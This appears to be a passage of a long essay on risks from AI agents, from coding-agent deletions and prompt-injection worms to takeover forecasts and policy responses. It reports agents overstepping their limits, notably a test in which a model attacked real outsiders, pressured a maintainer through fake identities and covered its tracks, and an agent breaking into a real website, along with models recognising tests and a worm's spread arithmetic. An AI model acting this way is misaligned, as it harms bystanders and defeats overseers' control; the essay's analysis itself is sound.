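An attack on Cline, a coding agent, is closer to the mechanism he feared. AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* reports that somebody exploited a Claude-powered system that sorted problem reports on GitHub, then published an unauthorised version of Cline's software. Anyone can usually post such a report on a public project, so the system was reading text from strangers. The attack caused far less damage than a disaster would.

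The Binance theft was large enough to fit the prediction, but it began with deceived employees. Someone who counts any huge theft involving an AI tool could say the prediction came true. Read more strictly, the prediction requires a hijacked coding agent and a very large loss in the same event, which had not happened by 5 December.

### A small rate at a large scale

Suppose, for illustration, that agents make one destructive error per million sessions and that people run ten million sessions a day. Agents would then make ten destructive errors a day, or 3,650 a year. A programmer who ran five sessions a day would encounter one about every 550 years, so almost every user could honestly recommend the product despite the daily losses.

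At this hypothetical rate, agents would have made 920 destructive errors between May and July. Atherton's roundup for those months lists one attempted deletion. Either agents made far fewer errors, or nearly all their errors went unrecorded, and the counts cannot show which.

Rarer and more serious errors are even harder to rule out. An error with a probability of one in ten billion per session would happen about once every 1,000 days. Under the 3/*n* rule for a run without failures, testers would need 30 billion clean sessions to rule out a rate that high with the usual confidence, which is about eight years of use by everyone in this example.

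Small, separate losses do not add up to a catastrophe. Losing one database does not make the next loss worse, and many victims can restore their data, as PocketOS and Jason Lemkin did. Operators also respond to these incidents, as when Replit separated its customers' databases after the Lemkin case and Railway added a delay to its deletions.

However, users do not always become more careful. Transformer reported that demand for OpenClaw still seemed to be growing after a week of headlines about its security. It noted that most victims until then had knowingly taken the risk, but that a hijacked agent could also expose the emails of people who had written to its owner. Those people can't protect themselves by not using agents themselves.

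Harm would be much greater only if an error reached a critical system, many systems failed together, or someone directed the damage.

### Agents in infrastructure, finance and weapons

Suppose a water company lets an agent control the chlorine in its supply, and the agent confuses two units of measurement. The mistake could poison people only if the agent can change the dose without approval, the pump can deliver a dangerous amount, and no alarm stops the water before it reaches homes. A well-designed plant has physical limits and separate sensors that work whatever the agent does. Letting the agent change the alarm settings too would remove some of that protection, just as the deletion at PocketOS removed both the database and its backups.

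There is no well-documented case of an agent causing a disaster like this. An entry in the OECD monitor describes people using AI to write malicious code that gave them control of industrial equipment. This shows that attackers are interested in such equipment, but they used the AI from outside, and the operator had not put it in control of the equipment.

Physical limits help less when a system causes harm by failing to act. Atherton's roundup includes a Google system that reportedly underestimated the huge earthquake in Turkey in February 2023 and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The system was not a language-model agent, but the case shows how one automated judgement can affect a whole region, especially if people have come to rely on the warnings.

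Companies are already giving AI agents direct control of money. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) describes a service that lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade cryptocurrency from users' accounts. The service has no built-in limit on losses, although users can limit how much they put in the account the agent uses. A bad trade can therefore empty one account. The wider economy would be in danger only if many agents sold at the same time and banks or funds owed more than they could pay.

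In 2012 faulty automated trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. The firm needed a rescue, but the markets continued to function. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too fast. Cryptocurrency markets generally lack a common halt, so the first serious failure is more likely to happen there than on a stock exchange.

Weapons are the most direct route to deadly harm. Transformer reported that in January 2026 the Pentagon ordered the development of agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the *kill chain* is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). Atherton's list includes an American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly implicated. It also includes a 2025 incident in which an unmanned US Navy vessel reportedly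 capsized a support boat after receiving an accidental command.

Neither entry establishes that an agent's mistake killed anyone. AI's role in the school strike is an allegation, and targeting software isn't necessarily a language-model agent. But a strike can't be undone, whereas lost code can often be restored from a backup, so targeting would require a much lower error rate than programming.

The main protection is requiring a person to approve each attack. It is weaker if the officer sees only the agent's summary of the evidence, or approves so many targets that each gets only a few seconds. Marcus's example of an idiot with the nuclear codes could happen only if a government removed even this protection. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An agent could still contribute to a nuclear crisis by giving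 a president false information, but other intelligence sources would have to fail to correct the error, and a person would still have to act on it.

### One fault in many products

A second check helps only if it is independent of the first. Thousands of products use the same few models, and two products built on the same model may miss the same problem.

Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious agent failure in a year. If the failures are independent, about 100 companies will have one each year, and the number will almost never exceed 150. If all the failures come from one shared fault, there are no failures in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 10,000 companies have one at once. The average is 100 a year in both cases, but 10,000 failures at once might overwhelm repair firms and insurers that can easily handle 100.

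In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. The requests show that these insurers find the risk hard to price, but not that they expect a disaster.

Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. Most of the computers were working again within about a week. The update could do this damage without any intelligence because it had privileged access to so many machines, as Marcus's argument would predict.

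AI models seem to share weaknesses. In Gray Swan's competition, one group of nearly identical attacks worked on nine different models. But an attacker also needs a suitable opening in each product, and products differ in the tools and permissions they give the model. Central control can also help a company protect all of a tool's users without each of them installing anything, as Anthropic did when it stopped its web tool from following links. A shared fault is most dangerous when it does irreversible damage before the company notices.

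### Instructions that spread between agents

A malicious instruction could also spread by itself if each agent that followed it passed it on to others. In 2024 the researchers Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built such a worm and showed it spreading between email assistants in a test. OpenClaw's users later connected huge numbers of agents through Moltbook, where a worm could have reached many of them.

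Whether a worm spreads depends on two numbers. If each infected agent sends the instruction to *k* new agents, and each of those follows it with probability *p*, then one infection produces on average

*R* = *k* × *p*

new infections. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases. If *R* is below 1 the outbreak dies out, and if it is above 1 the outbreak can grow until it runs out of agents to infect.

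Suppose each infected agent emails 100 others. At the 0.5% success rate that attackers achieved against Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition, *R* is 0.5, so an outbreak that starts with one agent would infect two on average, including the first. At the 8.5% rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, *R* is 8.5, and the fifth round alone would add about 44,000 infections. A modest improvement in resistance can therefore stop an epidemic, even if it doesn't protect every user.

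These rates are only a rough guide. A worm has to make the agent both do harm and copy the instruction, which is harder than causing one action. But its author would choose an attack that works unusually well. The best attacks in the competition worked again at least half the time on the same model, which would make *R* at least 50.

Email companies can block a worm's message once they recognise it, and requiring agents to get approval before sending anything would slow its spread. A worm that told each agent to reword the message would be harder to block. There is no public record of a worm spreading between AI agents and causing widespread damage. Transformer reports that the marketplace for OpenClaw skills contained hundreds that installed malicious software, but users had to add those skills themselves.

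A successful worm could steal a lot of data and disrupt many businesses. It would kill people only if it reached poorly protected hospitals, power supplies or similar systems, so its worst effects depend on how much access organisations have given their agents.

### Criminals and terrorists

In 2023, Marcus was most worried about what criminals would do with language models. He drew on a report in which Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned that the models could make fraud more convincing and help terrorists. Marcus offered a 1% chance of catastrophe, but only as a thought experiment.

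The criminal part of his forecast has come true. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-linked group had used Claude Code against roughly 30 targets. The agent reportedly carried out 80 to 90% of the work, from finding weaknesses to extracting data, before Anthropic blocked it. The AI Incident Database has since listed reports of agents being used to attack Thailand's finance ministry, Taiwanese government systems and healthcare organisations in Argentina. In Taipei, an attacker reportedly used agents to extract emergency dispatch records.

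These attackers benefit from agents that work well. Random failures hinder a thief just as they hinder an airline, although a thief can more easily try again. Better reliability should therefore reduce accidents but make this kind of misuse worse. The danger is real, but it comes mostly from the misuse of capable AI and only partly from what "mediocre AI" describes.

Terrorism could be deadlier. Atherton lists allegations that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University, and reports that an attacker used it to plan a stabbing that injured three pupils at a school in Finland. Both cases involve a chatbot giving advice, and neither required a new kind of weapon. It is hard to know whether the attackers would have done the same without ChatGPT.

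Marcus's worst scenarios, a nuclear war or a pathogen worse than Covid-19, require much more. To cause a pandemic, terrorists would need materials, laboratory skill and a pathogen that spreads, and they would have to avoid detection. An unreliable agent could ruin their project at many points. Provoking a nuclear war would require leaders to believe a deception and respond with nuclear weapons. No confirmed public case shows terrorists using an agent to cause mass deaths. A government that waited for one before taking precautions would act too late, but it has to base those precautions on tests of what AI can do, because past incidents can't establish whether AI could cause such a catastrophe.

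### Many smaller harms

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that AI could cause an existential catastrophe gradually as well as through a single disaster. In the *decisive* kind of risk, one event, such as a takeover by a very capable AI, destroys or permanently cripples humanity. In the *accumulative* kind, many smaller harms weaken a society's institutions over time, until a shock it would once have survived, such as a war or a financial crisis, causes a collapse.

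In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the harms make one another worse. Manipulation and surveillance reduce trust, security failures disrupt services, and economic trouble makes governments less able to respond. No individual system has to be very intelligent, so on her account the kind of harm Marcus worries about could become catastrophic without one spectacular accident.

Small harms of this kind are well documented. Atherton classed 19 of the 148 entries as failures in legal documents, policy papers, journalism and other formal records. A South African government policy paper reportedly cited works that did not exist, and an Indian tribunal reportedly relied on invented precedents. The AI Incident Database also reports that one of Anthropic's agents sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. In Brazil, fraud with cloned voices and fake videos costs the economy up to 57.8 billion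 reais a year, according to an estimate in the OECD's monitor. Most of these cases involve chatbots or deepfakes rather than agents.

Such harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than institutions can repair them. If AI added ten units of damage a year and institutions repaired half of all outstanding damage by the end of each year, the damage left over would never exceed ten units. If they repaired only a tenth, it would climb towards 90. If the damage also slowed repair, for instance because false filings left judges less time to check the others, it might grow without limit.

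So far, there are clear signs that institutions are repairing harm from AI use. According to Atherton's list, courts have punished lawyers for invented citations, and two Australian newspapers removed an opinion article over the undisclosed use of Copilot, an AI assistant.

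## How should this risk rank against others from AI?

People who agree about the damage agents have done so far still disagree about how much it matters compared with other dangers from AI. Marcus wants today's agents off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to adapt to AI much as it adapted to electricity. The computer scientists Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton worry most about more capable systems that nobody can control. Many programmers would rather accept the risk than give up their agents.

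### Marcus and the defective car

On 26 September, Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relayed a report by the news site Axios that there had been at least tens of thousands of agent incidents at OpenAI and other companies. Most had caused no known harm in the real world. He complained that the US government had opened no investigation and ordered no recall.

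Two weeks later, the New York Times reported a fairly serious incident at Anthropic, and Marcus himself called for a recall in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026). He wrote that current agents "simply cannot be trusted" and that companies should withdraw them until they can be fixed, "just like a car with defective brakes".

The comparison with cars is his best argument. A regulator who finds bad brakes only has to show that the defect is serious and that drivers can't protect themselves from it. The regulator doesn't have to show that most drivers will crash, or that bad brakes kill more people than drink-driving. Many users of agents are in a similar position to those drivers, because they can't tell in advance which task will go wrong.

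Faulty brakes can be repaired, but nobody knows how to make a language model immune to prompt injection, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it very possible that nobody ever will. A recall that lasted until agents were fixed could therefore become a permanent ban on agents with open access to the internet.

The number of incidents also depends heavily on what counts as one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity, mostly from tests and training. The search found four cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, and no others as serious. Axios's total of tens of thousands may include much milder events, so the two counts are compatible, but a regulator would need to know how many of Axios's incidents resembled those four.

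Marcus worries about more than agents. In October, *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) listed deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation, surveillance and a wave of hacking that some people called "Black October". He conceded that the effects on employment had been more modest than some expected. Recalling agents would do little about most of the harms he listed.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology

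In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Both changed society profoundly, but over decades, and people remained in control of them. The essay distinguishes between inventing a new method, making useful products, and the much slower process of organisations changing how they work.

Unreliability slows this last step. A hospital cannot hand over diagnosis to a system that fails unpredictably, however well it does on tests. One of the essay's examples is a tool that the American company Epic built to predict sepsis. It did well in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. On this view, institutions are most cautious about the most dangerous uses of AI.

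Nobody can foresee every failure, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for *resilience*, the ability to notice harm, limit it and recover. They prefer this to restricting powerful AI to a few companies, which they argue would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a small number of systems, so that a failure in those systems would affect everyone.

The accidents with coding agents partly support them. Replit and Railway changed their products within days or weeks, and most of the victims got their data back. But the essay's argument does not easily explain how OpenClaw spread. Its users gave an unreliable agent their passwords and inboxes within weeks, because a person at home has no purchasing department, safety committee or regulator to slow them down. Unreliability seems to delay adoption much more in hospitals and banks than on personal computers, many of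 which also hold other people's messages or an employer's code.

Resilience also requires a loss that people can recover from, and Christiano and Hinton doubt that the worst one would be.

### Losing control

Christiano helped develop the standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In November 2026 he gave three lectures in Toronto in a series hosted by Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

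He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible (Wells).

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he also thought the risk of AI takeover in the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

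Hinton argues that a model rewarded in training for answers that score well can learn to score well without acquiring the aims its trainers had in mind. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports him saying at the lectures that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. He compared a person supervising a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an adult.

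Testing might reveal the problem before release, but Christiano pointed out that models can recognise tests and adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He added that a system working against human control could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against one another. A government that tried to shut it down might then face a public unsure whether to blame the AI, the companies or the government.

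The best reason to rank this risk first is that nobody could try again after an AI takeover. When PocketOS lost its database, Railway could still add a delay to protect other customers, but people would no longer be able to make such fixes after a takeover.

The probabilities are much less well supported than the reasoning about irreversibility. They are one expert's judgement, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. Christiano changed his mind partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month (Constantin). Those results are good evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but they don't show that it would try to take control. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that such estimates were too unreliable to guide policy.

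Hinton also worries about disasters short of a takeover. In an interview described in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), he warned of an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl.

### Are agents worth the risk?

Willison, who named prompt injection and the lethal trifecta, is also an enthusiastic user of coding agents. In an October 2025 talk, *Living dangerously with Claude*, he argued both for and against running Claude Code with its permission checks switched off. With them off, he could give the agent a problem and do something else while it worked, and it felt like a different product to him. To limit the danger, he recommended running it in a sandbox, preferably on somebody else's computer.

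A rough calculation shows why so many programmers take the risk. Suppose each session with an agent saves five minutes, and one session in a million destroys something that takes 1,000 hours to replace. A million sessions then save about 83,000 hours and lose 1,000. The agent would have to be about 83 times as destructive before its users lost time overall.

The calculation fails when the losses fall on somebody else. A programmer who risks only a personal project can weigh the risk and benefit alone. But if an agent leaks a user's inbox, the people who wrote to that user are harmed without having benefited from the agent. It is also hard to see very rare and very large losses in the average, and they may not have happened yet.

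Some people go further and say that the alarming incidents come from careless or artificial set-ups rather than from agents themselves. Many people who commented on the PocketOS accident blamed the company's founder. The trade news site Forkast reports that Anthropic made a similar point about three break-ins by its models during security tests, describing them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims.

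That explanation fits at least one of the three quite well. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a test in which the fictional company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real website. Claude couldn't reach the fictional target, so it found the real site online and broke into it. The company that built the test had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection. Better test design would have prevented this, although a careful human tester would probably have wondered why they had internet access.

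### Sepsis and cancer

In March 2023, after Marcus published his warning, the Google researcher Dan Brickley challenged him to say where AI ranked among other dangers. Marcus called the request a red herring. He replied that doctors should still work on sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer. Car accidents kill fewer than either, he said, but nobody should repeal seatbelt laws (Marcus). He added that AI might worsen several other dangers, including pandemics and misinformation, so ranking it separately would understate its importance.

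He was right that a low rank is no reason to ignore a problem. Seatbelts are worthwhile because they are cheap and save many lives, wherever car accidents rank among causes of death. The harm an extra dollar or hour can prevent is a better guide to priorities than the total harm. Suppose accidents with agents cost a country $1 billion a year, and a $10 million programme of separate backups and narrower permissions would halve that. Suppose also that another danger costs $20 billion a year, but the same money would reduce it by only 1%. The $10 million should go to the smaller problem, where it would save $500 million instead of $200 million.

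But Brickley's request has some merit. Money, skilled people and legislative time are limited, so somebody has to decide what to do first. Some measures also conflict. Restricting powerful models to a few closely supervised companies might reduce the chance of a takeover, but it would create the dependence that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. A government can't decide whether to impose that restriction without some judgement of which danger is worse.

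Very unlikely disasters make such judgements harder. Suppose a takeover would kill one person in ten, or about 800 million people. At Christiano's 10%, the expected toll is 80 million deaths in the next year. Even someone who thinks his estimate is 100 times too high would expect 800,000 deaths, far more than accidents with agents could plausibly cause in that time. *Big bang, low bar* defends this kind of reasoning against critics who dismiss existential risk from AI as speculation. It argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

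But no evidence shows whether the right probability is 10%, 0.1% or one in a billion, and the ranking depends on it. If a vivid story and a guessed probability were enough to rank a risk first, almost any imagined catastrophe could come first. The principle gives governments a good reason to investigate the risk of a takeover, but not to neglect a known defect that they could repair cheaply this year.

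### Do distant fears crowd out present ones?

The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in the Washington Post in 2021 that people should stop worrying about an evil superintelligence and fear what AI already was. He was concerned about its effects on jobs and its use by authoritarian governments. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Acemoglu's reasons for thinking AI was harmful now were not evidence that it would be harmless later. If anything, people's failure to control the current technology should make them more nervous about a stronger version.

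Alexander's answer is logically correct, but it doesn't settle the practical complaint that public attention is limited. The journal Nature made this complaint in a 2023 editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential threats from AI, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

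The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February 2024 experiment, with 3,000 Americans, and by 0.25 in the June experiment, with 4,800. Concern about immediate harms also rose on the same scale, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June rise could easily have been chance once the researchers allowed for the number of things they had tested.

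The only result in the other direction came from the May experiment, with 3,000 people in Britain and the United States. After reading about existential threats, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The adjusted result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so a few odd results were likely. In the June experiment, where every participant rated all the statements, ratings were 0.11 points higher instead, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

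This is good evidence against the idea that reading about doomsday makes people care less about present harms. Participants also rated the immediate harms as more likely than the existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it concludes from the experiment that the distraction claim is simply untrue. An experiment in which people read five headlines in one sitting can't show how a research funder divides a budget over ten years, or which bill a parliament debates first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that the experiment weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open the questions about funding, expertise and regulators.

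The evidence for distraction at that level is also thin. In one popular version of the argument, talk of existential risk creates hype, the hype attracts investment, and the investment draws attention from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success may have caused the investment, which may then have made people worry about where AI was heading.

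The two kinds of concern can also support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse, so reducing those harms would help with both. Hoes and Gilardi drew a modest conclusion, with Gilardi saying in a University of Zurich announcement that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Marcus had told his critics something similar two years earlier.

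### An attack that was not a simple mistake

Marcus's 2023 argument was about systems that do damage because they make errors. An incident in July 2026 fits that description less well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

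In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, while the other five models never did. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

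The agent had the wrong target, and in some runs a faulty prompt led it to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the test. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet connection and the missing filters. AISI also stressed that the public can't use the models in this configuration.

But a mistaken target doesn't explain the deception. An assistant that misreads a date and buys the wrong ticket carries out a sensible plan based on a false belief. Mythos 5 tried to deceive a person who stood in its way, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and changed its approach when the deception began to fail. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Like a genie in the stories, the AI fulfills a request in a way that the person who made it would never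 have accepted.

The agent may have believed that the maintainer was part of the simulation, which would make the deception more like a move in a game. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

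The model's answers to direct questions show that it could have worked out the truth from the information it had, though they don't prove that it considered the harm while it was attacking. AISI (2026) reports that even telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. AISI therefore treats the incident partly as a failure of *alignment* (whether a model reliably acts as people intend and respects the limits they set). Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

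Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because otherwise such a mention could excuse almost anything the model did in a test.

The July incident is consistent with Marcus's conclusion, since it involved a great deal of access and no superintelligence. But it weakens his explanation that power matters more than intelligence, because the agent used its intelligence to seek more power than anyone had given it. A weaker model with the same internet connection would probably have failed the task and stopped. The word "mediocre" describes the agent that emptied a developer's folders much better than it describes this one.

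It also gives reason to doubt that reliability will solve the problem. An agent that attacked a bystander in every run would get a perfect score for consistency in Rabanser's framework. More training on difficult tasks might remove ordinary blunders while making an attack of this kind more likely to succeed. Restricting the agent's access would protect people from both blunders and attacks, and AISI has concluded that containment should not rely on the model to stay within its limits. In several of the July cases, only a watchful person kept the agent from succeeding.

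Christiano used the same incident in Toronto as an example of a system gaming its task (Field). He sees it as an early, clumsy version of something that future models may do well enough to escape notice. Marcus sees what happened in July as another reason for a recall. The evidence fits both readings, since the agent could plan a deception but could not fool one careful maintainer.

### What each side wants done

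Marcus wants governments to investigate incidents and remove open-ended agents from the market until they are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve defences, monitor how AI fails in use, and hold products to ordinary safety and consumer law. Willison would confine the agent and remove at least one part of the lethal trifecta.

Christiano instead wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. If the companies later slowed down for safety, a rival who had stolen their methods could race ahead. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, deep enough to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. He admitted few people share his view but thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at the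 two companies agreed on it (Constantin).

His proposal overlaps with Marcus's concerns, even though their forecasts differ. A token with far more access than it needed let an agent delete PocketOS's database, and weak security could also let a thief take the algorithms behind a much more dangerous system. Tighter control over who and what can reach important systems would help whichever of them is right. Incident reports that include the number of sessions without trouble would also help, because all four positions rest partly on guesses about how often agents go wrong.

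They disagree much more about speed. A pause in algorithmic research would leave every existing agent in use. Narayanan and Kapoor opposed a halt to training in 2023 for that reason. Marcus's recall would not stop a company from training a stronger model privately. Programmers who depend on agents would lose most from the recall but might hardly notice the pause.

Legal liability could address the objection that users get the benefits while other people bear some of the losses. If a company had to pay when its agent leaked a stranger's emails, it would have a reason to limit the agent's access. Courts would still have to divide the blame between the model's maker, the company that supplied the tools and the user who switched off the checks.

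In the US Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran have sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu said in August that AISI's findings made it much more urgent to pass the bill before the end of the year (Forkast). A kill switch is useful against an agent that misbehaves for days, as in the AISI test, where the activity began on 25 July and the alarm came on the 28th. AISI contained it within about an hour of discovery. A kill switch would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was deleted in nine seconds.

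Official guidance specifically for agents is still new. In January 2026 Singapore published a voluntary framework that advises organisations to limit what agents can reach, make particular people accountable for them, and train the staff who use them. That month the US standards agency NIST asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, and in February it started a programme on agent standards. Britain's AISI has guidelines for sandboxes. After the July incident, it decided that testers must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It also referred businesses to advice from the National Cyber Security Centre and to a joint appeal by the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), but both cover AI and cybersecurity in general.

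Most of this guidance is for organisations with security staff. It is much less useful to someone who installs OpenClaw at home and connects it to an inbox, and who may never have heard of the agencies that wrote it.
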